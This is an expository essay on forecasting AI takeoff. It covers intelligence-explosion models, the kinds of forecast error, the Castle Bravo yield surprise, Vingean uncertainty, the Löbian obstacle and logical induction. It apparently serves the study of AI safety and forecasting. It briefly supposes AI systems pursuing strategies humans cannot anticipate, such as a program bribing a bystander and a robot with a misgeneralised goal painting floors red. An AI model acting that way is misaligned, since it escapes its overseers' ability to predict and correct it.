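# Unmodelled surprises in forecasts of superintelligent self-improvement and takeoff

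## Takeoff forecasts and the ways they can be surprised

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems then do the next round. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at AI research to far beyond it. A shorter takeoff would leave less time to test such systems, regulate them or correct mistakes, and published guesses at its length run from days to decades. Most of the careful guesses rest on models, and every model leaves something out. Forecasting takeoff has a further difficulty that most forecasting lacks, because systems more capable than the forecasters would do much of the work and might find things that no forecaster thought to include.

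### Good and Vinge

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument for takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess at the principles of later ones, which ultraintelligent machines would design.

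The argument does not settle how much better each machine would be than the last. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question about returns on investment and explains it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, k is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If k is one half, a first gain of 1 leads to a gain of 1/2, then 1/4, and the total never passes 2. Yudkowsky calls this a fizzle. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds to economic growth gradually, and if k is well above 1, Good's intelligence explosion follows.

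In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". Extrapolation works while the same kind of mind is driving progress, but on this view it stops working once a more capable kind takes over. Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise perhaps even the researchers who caused it. Vinge still forecast a date, saying that an arrival before 2005 or after 2030 would be a surprise, a window that is still open. The claim of ignorance covered what happens after the arrival, which is the period a takeoff forecast tries to describe.

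### What goes into a takeoff model

A takeoff model is a set of equations or rules that turns assumptions about AI research into a forecast of takeoff. The assumptions usually concern the supply of computing power, the amount of human and artificial research labour, and how much a given amount of research improves the next system. The forecast is a curve of capability over time or the number of months between two milestones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model is an extreme case. Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Because nobody knows the right inputs, forecasters often give each one a range and run the model many times, which produces a probability distribution over curves.

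A toy model shows how such forecasts go wrong. Suppose that the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and that each generation doubles the speed of the AI researchers who build the next. The first four generations then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so the forecast is that the researchers will work sixteen times as fast as at the start after 22.5 months.

### Four kinds of miss

Sometimes a forecast misses because of bad luck. Suppose a model included a one-in-ten chance that the first training run would fail and delay the project by six months, and the run does fail. The model can still be correct, because one-in-ten events should happen one time in ten. Good's forecast may have missed in this way. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but a forecaster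 who claims only that much confidence should expect to be wrong fairly often. Telling bad luck from a bad model takes many forecasts with known results, and AI forecasting has few. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, lists this shortage among the field's main weaknesses.

A parameter error is a wrong number in a model that has the right parts. If each generation makes the researchers only 1.5 times as fast, instead of twice as fast, they need seven generations and about 34 months to pass a sixteenfold speedup. Forecasters can deal with this kind of error by finding the right number or by using a wide enough range for it.

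Changing a parameter's value cannot fix a structural error, because the model lacks a factor or relates its factors wrongly. Suppose that 3 of the original 12 months go to experiments that run at the same pace however fast the researchers think. The first four generations now take 12, 7.5, 5.25 and about 4.1 months, 29 in all, and no later generation can take less than 3 months. A forecaster could adjust the speed-up factor until the toy model also gave 29 months for these four generations. The adjusted model would still predict later generations within weeks, and eventually within hours, because any factor above 1 shrinks the intervals towards zero.

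Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model in which world population grew along a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case 2026. Changing the model's constants would have moved the date, but no choice of constants would have made the curve level off, as actual population growth has begun to do.

The last kind of miss is an outcome the forecast did not include. The toy model outputs only a number of months, so it has no correct output if governments halt all large training runs after the second generation. A less dramatic case seems at least as likely. AI researchers could become a hundred times faster at writing code but barely faster at choosing which experiment to run, and then "sixteen times as fast" would no longer identify a particular moment. Models of intelligence growth generally have this problem because they plot a single quantity, and Thorstad notes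 that several commentators doubt whether general intelligence is a coherent quantity.

An unmodelled surprise is an outcome caused by something the forecasting model does not contain. It can come from a structural error or an event missing from the list, but not from bad luck or wrong numbers. The term is broader than "unknown unknown", which means a possibility the forecaster has not thought of and so has not given its own probability. Forecasters also leave out many things they know about, because they cannot measure them or because including them would make the equations unmanageable. For example, most forecasters have certainly thought of the halt in the example above.

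### Putting a number on surprise

Information theory has a standard measure of surprise. If a forecaster gave an outcome the probability p, the surprise when it happens is

surprise = −log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit. The failed training run, at one in ten, carries 3.3 bits, and a one-in-1,024 event carries 10. Each halving of the probability adds one bit.

The formula for surprise requires p, the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a takeoff of under a year, 50% to one of between one and five years, and 30% to anything longer, and then governments permanently halt training. The forecaster never gave that outcome a probability, so there is no value for p. Entering zero because the listed outcomes already add up to 100% would make the surprise infinite. It would also record a judgement that a halt was impossible,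 when the forecaster had only assumed that takeoff would run its course.

Adding a line for "something not on my list" only partly helps. If the forecaster had given that line 5% and scaled down the others, the news that something unlisted had happened would carry 4.3 bits. The halt itself would carry at least that much, because it is only one of the things the line covers. Nobody could work out how much more, since the forecaster never divided the 5% among particular possibilities.

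### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, its scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006) puts the best guess before the test at 6 megatons, with an estimated range of 4 to 8.

The usual explanation is a textbook example of structural error. The fuel was lithium deuteride, in which about 40% of the lithium was lithium-6 and nearly all the rest was lithium-7. A neutron that strikes lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers counted on this reaction and treated lithium-7 as inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6. On this account, the calculation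 left out a reaction involving more than half of the lithium.

If the account is right, more modesty about the modelled reactions would have greatly improved the forecast's score without correcting its mistake. Reading the range of 4 to 8 megatons as a bell curve centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a yield of 15 or more about 63 bits of surprise. If the designers had trusted their lithium-6 figures much less and tripled the standard deviation, the same result would have carried between 9 and 10 bits. But the calculation would still have put tritium from lithium-7 at zero, because that error didn't depend on the lithium-6 figures.

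The next bomb would expose the mistake. If its fuel were nearly pure lithium-6, the designers would keep their widened range even though the source of the extra yield was gone. If its fuel were natural lithium, which is less than 8% lithium-6, they would expect very little tritium even though the fuel could produce a good deal of it.

The lithium-7 story is probably wrong as history, though. It appears in Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, in popular books and in Los Alamos's own internal documents, but Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test estimated one channel of the tritium reaction at 50 millibarns (a measure of how likely a neutron is to cause it). By July a Los Alamos report put the reaction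 at 325 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302. But when Los Alamos simulated Bravo with its modern codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. Outsiders cannot easily repeat these calculations, but agreement between two weapons laboratories is fairly strong evidence.

The actual cause of the excess is unknown. Bates and Chadwick suggest the equations of state, which relate the pressure, density and temperature of the bomb's materials, and add that the real reason may never be fully understood. If the designers had the right equations but a wrong constant in them, Bravo was a parameter error after all, and wider error bars on that constant would have represented it properly. If the equations were missing something, the error was structural. Seventy years later, with access to the bomb's design and far better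 computers, two laboratories still cannot say which it was. Anyone who tries to sort a missed takeoff forecast into one of the four kinds should expect at least as much trouble.

Some planners had allowed for a yield of 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, report that the task force's scientists had asked the designers for a maximum possible yield as well as a likely one. The answer, sent by radiotelegram on 18 February 1954, gave a maximum about as large as the actual yield and described it as "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The radiotelegram contradicts the Nuclear Weapon Archive's statement that Bravo nearly doubled the estimated maximum, and it is the better evidence. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told planners the previous December to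 set aircraft distances by a personal upper limit above 15 megatons. This precaution may have saved aircrew lives. It worked because Ogle applied the margin to the whole device's yield, so it covered errors from any source, including sources nobody had identified.

Bravo's yield exceeded its forecast, but the same test series also brought a disappointment. Kunkle and Ristvet record that the results of a later shot, Koon, showed that another device due to be tested would not work as intended, and the task force cancelled that test. The surprises went in both directions, and the bombs could not select among them. By contrast, an AI system doing AI research would look for effects its designers had missed and use the ones that helped.

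Any takeoff forecast raises two questions about surprises. The first is whether forecasters should expect surprises from an agent smarter than they are, or only admit that surprises could happen. The second is whether such surprises are more likely to speed up takeoff than to slow it down. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that they are, because a smarter agent uses the helpful possibilities and ignores the rest. However, obstacles that nobody has listed would slow takeoff, and an agent cannot always avoid them.

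## Predicting an agent smarter than the predictor

Vinge thought that forecasting would break down once minds more capable than human ones took over. Later writers on AI kept only part of this claim. They used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while being fairly confident of the result those actions will bring about. This is common in chess, where a player facing a much stronger opponent can expect to lose without being able to predict the opponent's moves.

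### Deep Blue and a random player

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Suppose a weak player has to forecast Deep Blue's first move as White. There are 20 legal moves, and the forecaster, who has no idea how to choose among them, gives each one a probability of 5%. Exactly one of the 20 moves will occur, so the forecast is guaranteed to be calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 5% happen 5% of the time. But the forecast is close to useless, since any move Deep Blue makes will carry log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of surprise.

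Suppose a second computer plays by drawing each move at random, using the probabilities that the forecaster would give to Deep Blue's moves in that position. The forecaster has exactly the same beliefs about this random player's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet should expect to beat the random player easily and lose to Deep Blue. If the forecaster gives Deep Blue a 99% chance of winning, a Deep Blue victory will carry about 0.014 bits of surprise, far less than any one of the moves that produced it.

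A smaller game shows how a forecaster can have the same beliefs about two players' moves but opposite beliefs about their results. Suppose a player has three turns, with 20 possible moves at each, and wins only by finding the single good move every time. The forecaster cannot work out which moves are good. The random player chooses each move with probability 5%, regardless of which one is good, so it wins with probability (1/20)³, or one time in 8,000. Deep Blue can work out the good moves, so it wins every time. The forecaster still gives each of Deep Blue's possible moves a 5% chance, because to the forecaster each is equally likely to be the good one. A list of these probabilities leaves out the fact that Deep Blue's moves depend on which moves are good.

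A forecaster who could compute the whole game would know the good moves, and would give 100% to each of them when forecasting Deep Blue. That forecaster could work out the probability of a win from beliefs about moves, by multiplying the probabilities along each possible game and adding up the totals for games that end in a win. Nobody can do this for real chess, where about 35 legal moves in a typical position and 80 turns in a game give roughly 10¹²³ possible games. Real forecasters lack logical omniscience, which means knowing every consequence of what one already knows.

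An odd move by Deep Blue usually means that it is more likely to win than the forecaster thought. Suppose its obvious move would give it a 60% chance of winning, while a queen sacrifice seems to leave it with 5%. The forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that the sacrifice hides a forced win, which Deep Blue would find, and so gives the sacrifice a probability of 1%. If Deep Blue then plays it, the forecaster should conclude that the forced win exists, and Deep Blue's chance of winning rises from about 60% to 100%. If the random player makes the same sacrifice, also with a probability of 1%, and Deep Blue then takes over its position, the chance of winning is only about 6%. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2008, using Kasparov instead of Deep Blue as the example. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky described "a weird balance between the unpredictability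 of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

A surprising sacrifice isn't always good news. Suppose there is also one chance in 100 that the obvious move loses at once. In that case, Deep Blue would play the sacrifice because it is the less bad option. Averaged over both explanations, its chance of winning after a sacrifice is about 53%, slightly worse than before the move. This hardly matters in most chess positions, because a strong player has several decent moves and they would all have to fail together. It matters more where the obvious options share a weakness. If an AI system doing AI research dropped every standard method for a strange one, it might have found something better, or the standard methods might have stopped working.

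### Vinge's principle on three boards

The chess example is a case of a more general rule. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. This is because anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it a better player than themselves, though they still knew it would try to win.

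Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, credit the principle to Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named it after Vinge in 2013. It is a much weaker claim than Vinge's own, and some of Vinge's early critics, whose replies Yampolskiy collects, had already asked for something like it. Bostrom argued that one could predict, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics would still exclude some futures. Neither prediction requires knowing any particular action, because both concern results and limits. Bostrom also thought that much more detailed forecasts might be possible, but only for someone who knew the first superintelligence's values.

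A forecaster's list of the agent's options may also be incomplete. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when humans cannot think of all the strategies it might use. In the strong form, the agent relies on facts humans don't know, so they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but lacks the physics to see from a sketch why an air conditioner would work.

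Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that neither problem arises. A person who knows the basic strategy can play perfectly, so they will draw against any opponent, however intelligent, and can list in advance every move that doesn't lose. The opponent's exact moves may still be unpredictable, because it can open in any of four equivalent corners, but this doesn't affect the result.

Vinge's principle applies fully in chess, but uncontainability applies only in part, because the rules supply a complete list of legal moves and Deep Blue must choose from it. A forecaster who fails to predict a brilliant queen sacrifice has the move on the list but thinks it unlikely because they don't see why it is good. Vingean uncertainty therefore does not by itself imply that a smarter agent will do something its forecasters' models leave out. For that to happen, the models' list of possible actions must also be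 incomplete.

Every game takes place in the open world, which has no complete list of moves. Arbital gives the fanciful example of a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar but real experiment. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the best ones, to produce an oscillator. The resulting design used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this solution if the researchers had run it on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

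The genetic algorithm searched among designs that a human engineer would not have considered, though it was not smarter than its designers in any general sense. It also searched in the physical world, where a stray signal can be useful. Arbital allows for such cases, in which an agent is less competent than humans overall but still unpredictable because it searches a different part of the space of possible solutions. A forecaster should therefore expect some unmodelled surprises from AI research well before the systems doing it are superhuman.

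How many surprises to expect depends on how well people already understand the domain. Yampolskiy summarises the arguments for expecting many and for expecting few. The first is that people in the tenth century could not have listed the options of people in the twentieth, and there is little reason to think that the present generation is the first to know all the relevant laws. The second is that some domains are understood well enough to rule things out. Chemists, for example, can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. AI research seems to fall somewhere between these cases. Engineers know a good deal about the physical limits on chips and power supplies, so a forecaster can list the main hardware constraints with some confidence. There is no comparable list of ideas, because nobody has a theory of how capable the best possible learning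 algorithm would be on a given computer.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy went further and offered a proof that AI is unpredictable. By unpredictability Yampolskiy means that people cannot precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
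2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Making the same decisions would make the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof shows only that the person must fail to predict some of the superintelligence's decisions. It is compatible with a person who predicts 999 decisions out of 1,000, provided that the missed one matters enough for the superintelligence to count as smarter. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and proposes as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. The proof doesn't support that proportion, and tic-tac-toe is a counterexample, because the gap can be arbitrarily large without making the result surprising.

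The proof also assumes that anyone who can make the same decisions as an agent is as smart as that agent, which is not always true. A reader's comment under Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle points out that a person could, in theory, carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand and so predict its moves exactly. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a minute, with no breaks, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. Someone who owned a second Deep Blue could get the answer in time by running it. Neither method would make the person a chess master. The proof works only if the person must predict unaided and about as quickly as the machine decides, and Arbital's version of the principle does rule out help from a machine.

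This condition is realistic for takeoff forecasts because they concern systems that nobody has built. Developers can learn what a finished system will do in a test by running a copy of it for as long as they like, but forecasters have no copy of a future system to run.

The proof does not cover results. Yampolskiy agrees that the developers of chess and Go programs could predict that their programs would try to win, and he cites a finding from physics that supports the same point. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some automata, the only way to find the exact state after a million steps is to carry out all million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that such systems can still be predictable in a coarser description that ignores small-scale detail.

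Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, which doesn't follow from the proof. A system's safety depends on the outcomes it brings about, and someone who can't predict its individual actions may still be able to predict those outcomes.

A better-known argument from computer science has a similar gap. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Alfonseca and colleagues used this in 2021 to argue that no general method can determine, for every AI system, whether it is safe, because one could write a system that does harm exactly when some other program halts. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on whether anyone can predict AI systems, point out that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator either, yet engineers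 build reliable calculators by choosing programs they can analyse. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that developers will have the same freedom with highly intelligent systems. That worry is reasonable, but Turing's theorem doesn't settle it.

### When the predictor is also a machine

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system that designs its successor has the same problem as a human forecaster. It cannot check the design by working out what the successor would do in every situation. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if it could, it would already know what to do in those situations, and the successor would not be smarter. It has to approve the design on more abstract grounds. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives that name to reasoning about thinking systems, including one's own future self, without being able to predict their exact outputs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's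 announcement *New report* (2015) presents the problem as part of making sure that an intelligence explosion serves human interests.

Early research on the problem used agents that rely on formal proof. Such an agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, and it wants its successor to follow the same rule. The parent cannot name the successor's future actions, so it has to prove something about all of them at once, namely that any action the successor takes will be safe. The successor will take only actions that it has proved safe. The parent therefore needs to know that the successor's proofs lead to true conclusions. If both of them use the same formal system, T, the parent has to prove within T, for every statement φ of the form "this action is safe", that

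if T proves φ, then φ is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out in nearly every useful case. If T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent formal system of reasonable strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Add to T the assumption that φ is false, and call the enlarged system T*. T* then proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when T* is consistent, because a contradiction in T* would amount to a proof of φ in T. So T* proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

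If a parent agent could vouch for all the proofs of a successor that uses the same formal system, it could prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. It can vouch for a successor that uses a suitably weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for the next generation, so the agents would gradually lose their ability to prove things. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. Researchers call designs that avoid this decline tiling agents, because the same design can repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

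*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes agents that choose whatever action has the highest expected value, without demanding proof. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier reported, however, that many of the obstacles carried over to early attempts at probabilistic logic. The two views are compatible, since much depends on how an agent assigns its probabilities, but together they mean that switching to probabilities is not a solution on its own.

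The main result that Demski and colleagues sketch is that an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, even though it knows only that its decision rule will select its later action, and not which action that will be. This fits Vinge's principle, but the assumptions are restrictive. Each self-modification can change only one of the agent's responses, and the agent must know or overestimate the value of the action its decision rule will select. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and they consider it almost a violation of Vinge's principle. A takeoff forecaster would need similar knowledge, because the speed of takeoff depends on how much each modification improves the system as well as on whether it does.

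In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof, so that engineers can establish properties of the system even as it keeps changing. Amin thinks progress in software verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. Such proofs could show that a system keeps a property someone specified in advance, but not what the system will discover.

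### Beliefs about computations too long to run

A parent agent may have its successor's complete code but not the time to run it. To reduce its uncertainty about what the successor will do, the parent would have to think for longer, not learn more about the outside world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the question of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt about this, because the answer follows from arithmetic, and anyone who is certain of arithmetic would have to be equally certain of the digit.

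Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The prices change from day to day while a slow process proves theorems one after another. A series of prices is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can work out in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that many features of good reasoning follow from that condition.

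The digits of π illustrate why the condition is powerful. Suppose the market kept charging 30 cents for "the nth digit is a 7" as n increased. A trader could sell one share for each new digit. About a tenth of the shares would pay out $1, so the trader would gain 20 cents a share on average, and the profits would grow without limit. To prevent this, the market must lower the price to about 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. The market reaches the right probability without being given a theory of how π's digits behave.

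The same method works for programs that would take too long to run. Suppose a computer can efficiently write out a list of programs that all eventually halt, though some would take longer than the age of the universe. By the nth day, a logical inductor gives the nth program a probability of halting that approaches 1 as n grows, however long the programs take to run. If instead none of the programs ever halts, the inductor comes to give almost no probability to their halting within any time limit that a computer could calculate, even when no proof exists that they run for ever.

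A logical inductor can also become confident in its own reasoning. It comes to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms, even if that length grows as fast as any chosen computable function. This does not conflict with Gödel's result, since a high probability is not a proof. The inductor also trusts its own later probabilities. Conditional on later assigning a statement a probability above 95%, it now assigns that statement at least about 95%. Garrabrant and colleagues word the theorem to exclude paradoxical statements about the inductor's own beliefs. An agent that could reason about its successors in this way would have much of the trust in them that the proof-based agents could not get.

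In one sense, such an agent should expect outcomes that its own models lack. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any given time, and that the list keeps growing. The agent can therefore be sure that its later list will include possibilities missing from the present one. But it should not expect these additions to move an estimate in a predictable direction, because its current estimate already matches the average of the estimates it might have later. Suppose it gives its successor a 50% chance of passing some test, but also thinks that ideas it hasn't yet had will probably raise the chance to 70%. Then it should give 70% now, or somewhat less if it thinks the ideas may not come.

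The same reasoning applies to human forecasters. Forecasters who believe that surprises will make takeoff faster have a reason to change their forecast, so they cannot coherently add that belief to a finished one.

Logical induction has important limits as a guide to takeoff. Its guarantees concern long series of similar questions, and there are no good bounds on how long an inductor needs before its probabilities become reasonable. Until then, it may be badly wrong on any single question, and even certain of something false. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. Takeoff would be a single event, so neither a human forecaster nor a machine could correct its errors over a long series of similar cases.

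Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more pessimistic about an agent's knowledge of itself. Their premise is that no intelligent system can predict with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out. They defend this as intuitively plausible but don't prove it. If a fairly simple method could predict whether a highly intelligent system will behave safely, the system could apply the method to itself and skip the deliberation. The premise rules this out, so they conclude that no such method exists.

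The premise is plausible for particular choices but much less so for broad classes of choices. A chess program can be certain, before it begins its search, that it will choose a legal move. Logical induction also suggests that a reasoner can assign a sensible probability to the output of a computation it hasn't carried out. The argument does support the narrower point that there will often be no shortcut to predicting the details of a very intelligent system's decisions.

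### From a result to a speed

A forecaster has good reason to be confident that Deep Blue will win only if they know both its goal and its competence. Its programmers designed its search to win, and its past games show how well it plays. A version that tried to lose might be just as hard to predict from move to move, and a forecaster who thought it was trying to win would confidently predict the wrong winner.

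Goals are harder to know for AI systems that acquire them in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that forecasters who appeal to a known goal generally assume what they are supposed to show. If a system's goal is merely a summary of how it tends to behave, a forecaster has to predict its behaviour to know the goal. If the goal is something the system picked up in training, its developers may be mistaken about which goal it picked up. Their example is a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. The robot may have learned to solve mazes or to prefer red floors, and if it prefers red floors, it might paint the ground red once it has access to paint. A goal written in by engineers would avoid the problem, but today's most capable systems do not contain one.

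This objection is somewhat too strong, because a system that pursues the same goal through many varied tests provides evidence about that goal. But the evidence is weakest in circumstances very different from the tests, and takeoff would bring such circumstances. Estimates of competence have the same weakness. A forecaster can predict Deep Blue's chess results from its past chess games. A takeoff forecast has to use an AI system's record on research tasks that people have already set and marked to predict how well it would design systems beyond any that exist.

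Even a forecaster who knows exactly what an agent is trying to do and how competent it is may not know how quickly it will succeed. A forecaster can be nearly certain that Deep Blue will beat an amateur and still have little idea whether it will take 20 moves or 70. Greater skill tends to shorten the game, but the length also depends on the position and on how the amateur defends. Similarly, a forecaster might know that an AI system is trying to build a better successor and will do so better than any human team, which would make it very likely that the successor is an improvement. The size and timing of that improvement would still depend on how much room for improvement remains and how long the necessary work takes.

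In the toy model with fixed experiments, each generation takes at least 3 months, even if the researchers are perfectly competent and aim only for a faster takeoff. A clever enough researcher might find a way to do without those experiments, but a forecaster can't tell whether one exists just from being confident that the researcher is clever.

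## The argument that unknown unknowns make takeoff faster

A forecaster who can't tell whether a shortcut exists may still expect a clever enough researcher to find it if it does. Yudkowsky turned this into an argument about takeoff, in a two-page section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* titled "Returns on Unknown Unknowns". The section is informal, but its reasoning comes down to four premises:

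1. There are possibilities that forecasters don't know about. Some would help an AI system to improve itself and some would harm it.
2. An agent smarter than the forecasters will look for the helpful ones.
3. It will find at least some of them, and will be able to tell them from the harmful ones.
4. What it gains from them will help it to improve itself further.

The conclusion is that the expected returns on self-improvement are higher than a model built from known possibilities implies.

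Ignorance normally widens a forecast in both directions. Yudkowsky agrees that unknown unknowns "add generic variance", but thinks that a rational agent will select the good part of that variance. If the true laws of physics allowed some terrible investment, like a contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars, a superintelligence would not buy it.

Suppose that a known method would shorten work on the next generation of AI by 2 months, while a method nobody had listed would either shorten it by 6 months or lengthen it by 6, with equal probability. An agent that adopts the unlisted method blindly saves nothing on average, so the known method is better. An agent that can tell in advance whether the unlisted method will help saves 6 months half the time and uses the known method to save 2 months otherwise, for an average of 4. The 2-month gain over the known method comes entirely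 from this ability to tell. In a realistic search, the size of the gain depends on how many options there are and how reliable the agent's estimates are.

The conclusion applies to a model's output, not to a forecast that already allows for surprises, and it concerns the average length of takeoff. A 5% chance that a shortcut reduces a 12-month takeoff to 1 month lowers the average to about 11.5 months, but the most likely length is still 12 months.

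### Two analogies

Yudkowsky supports the argument with an analogy that he calls "important albeit dangerous". People in the twenty-first century can do things that would have looked like magic in the eleventh, although a thousand years isn't very long. Chimpanzees can't comprehend humans even though the two species have fairly similar brains. He infers that forecasters should give a significant probability to faster thinking or better brain algorithms producing almost any capability.

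People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, so the comparison between centuries is about what more time can produce at a fixed level of intelligence. It is good evidence that unlisted possibilities exist, but weaker evidence about what a fast-thinking machine could do. A machine that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would do a thousand years of thinking in a year, but much of the last millennium's progress depended on telescopes, mines, laboratories and a growing population. The comparison also depends on the dates chosen, because the thousand years before the eleventh century brought much smaller changes. Time alone therefore can't explain the progress made since then.

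The comparison between humans and chimpanzees supports the idea that a modest change in the design of a mind can open up possibilities that the less capable mind couldn't have imagined. But it is a single case, and its timing doesn't fit a fast takeoff well. The two lineages separated several million years ago, and modern humans spent most of their history using stone tools.

Neither comparison involves an agent that used its discoveries to redesign its own brain. Yudkowsky notes this elsewhere in the same work as a reason to expect AI to improve faster than humans did. He may be right, but without such an agent, the comparisons provide no direct evidence for the fourth premise, on which the link to takeoff depends.

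### Can intelligence find what nobody suspects?

The premise that a smarter agent will look for helpful possibilities is fairly safe. Yudkowsky contrasts such an agent with a heap of uranium bricks, which won't try to push out a control rod. An agent with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to look for ways around its obstacles, if the likely gain is worth the effort.

The 2011 post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, compared intelligence to a searchlight for unknown unknowns. A brighter light speeds up discovery only if its reach grows faster than the distance between discoveries. The post also argued that intelligence and evolution both depend on "dumb luck" for anything truly new, because nobody can deliberately look for something they don't suspect exists. People made many discoveries while looking for something else,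 and the noisiness of human brains might help by leading them away from obvious approaches.

One reader replied that innovations come more often where there are more scientists, with more time and better connections to one another, which would be odd if discovery were mostly luck. Another asked why a superintelligent AI couldn't test the idea that noise helps and add some to its own search.

Luck and intelligence are also less opposed than the post suggests. Suppose that every experiment has one chance in 1,000 of producing an unsuspected result, whoever runs it. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments a year will wait ten years for such a result on average, while an AI system that runs 10,000 will get ten a year. This answers the objection, but if the advantage comes only from running more experiments, a takeoff model that accounts for the amount of research already includes it. Surprises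 would make takeoff faster than such a model predicts only if the AI got more from each experiment, either by choosing better ones or by noticing results that a person would have missed.

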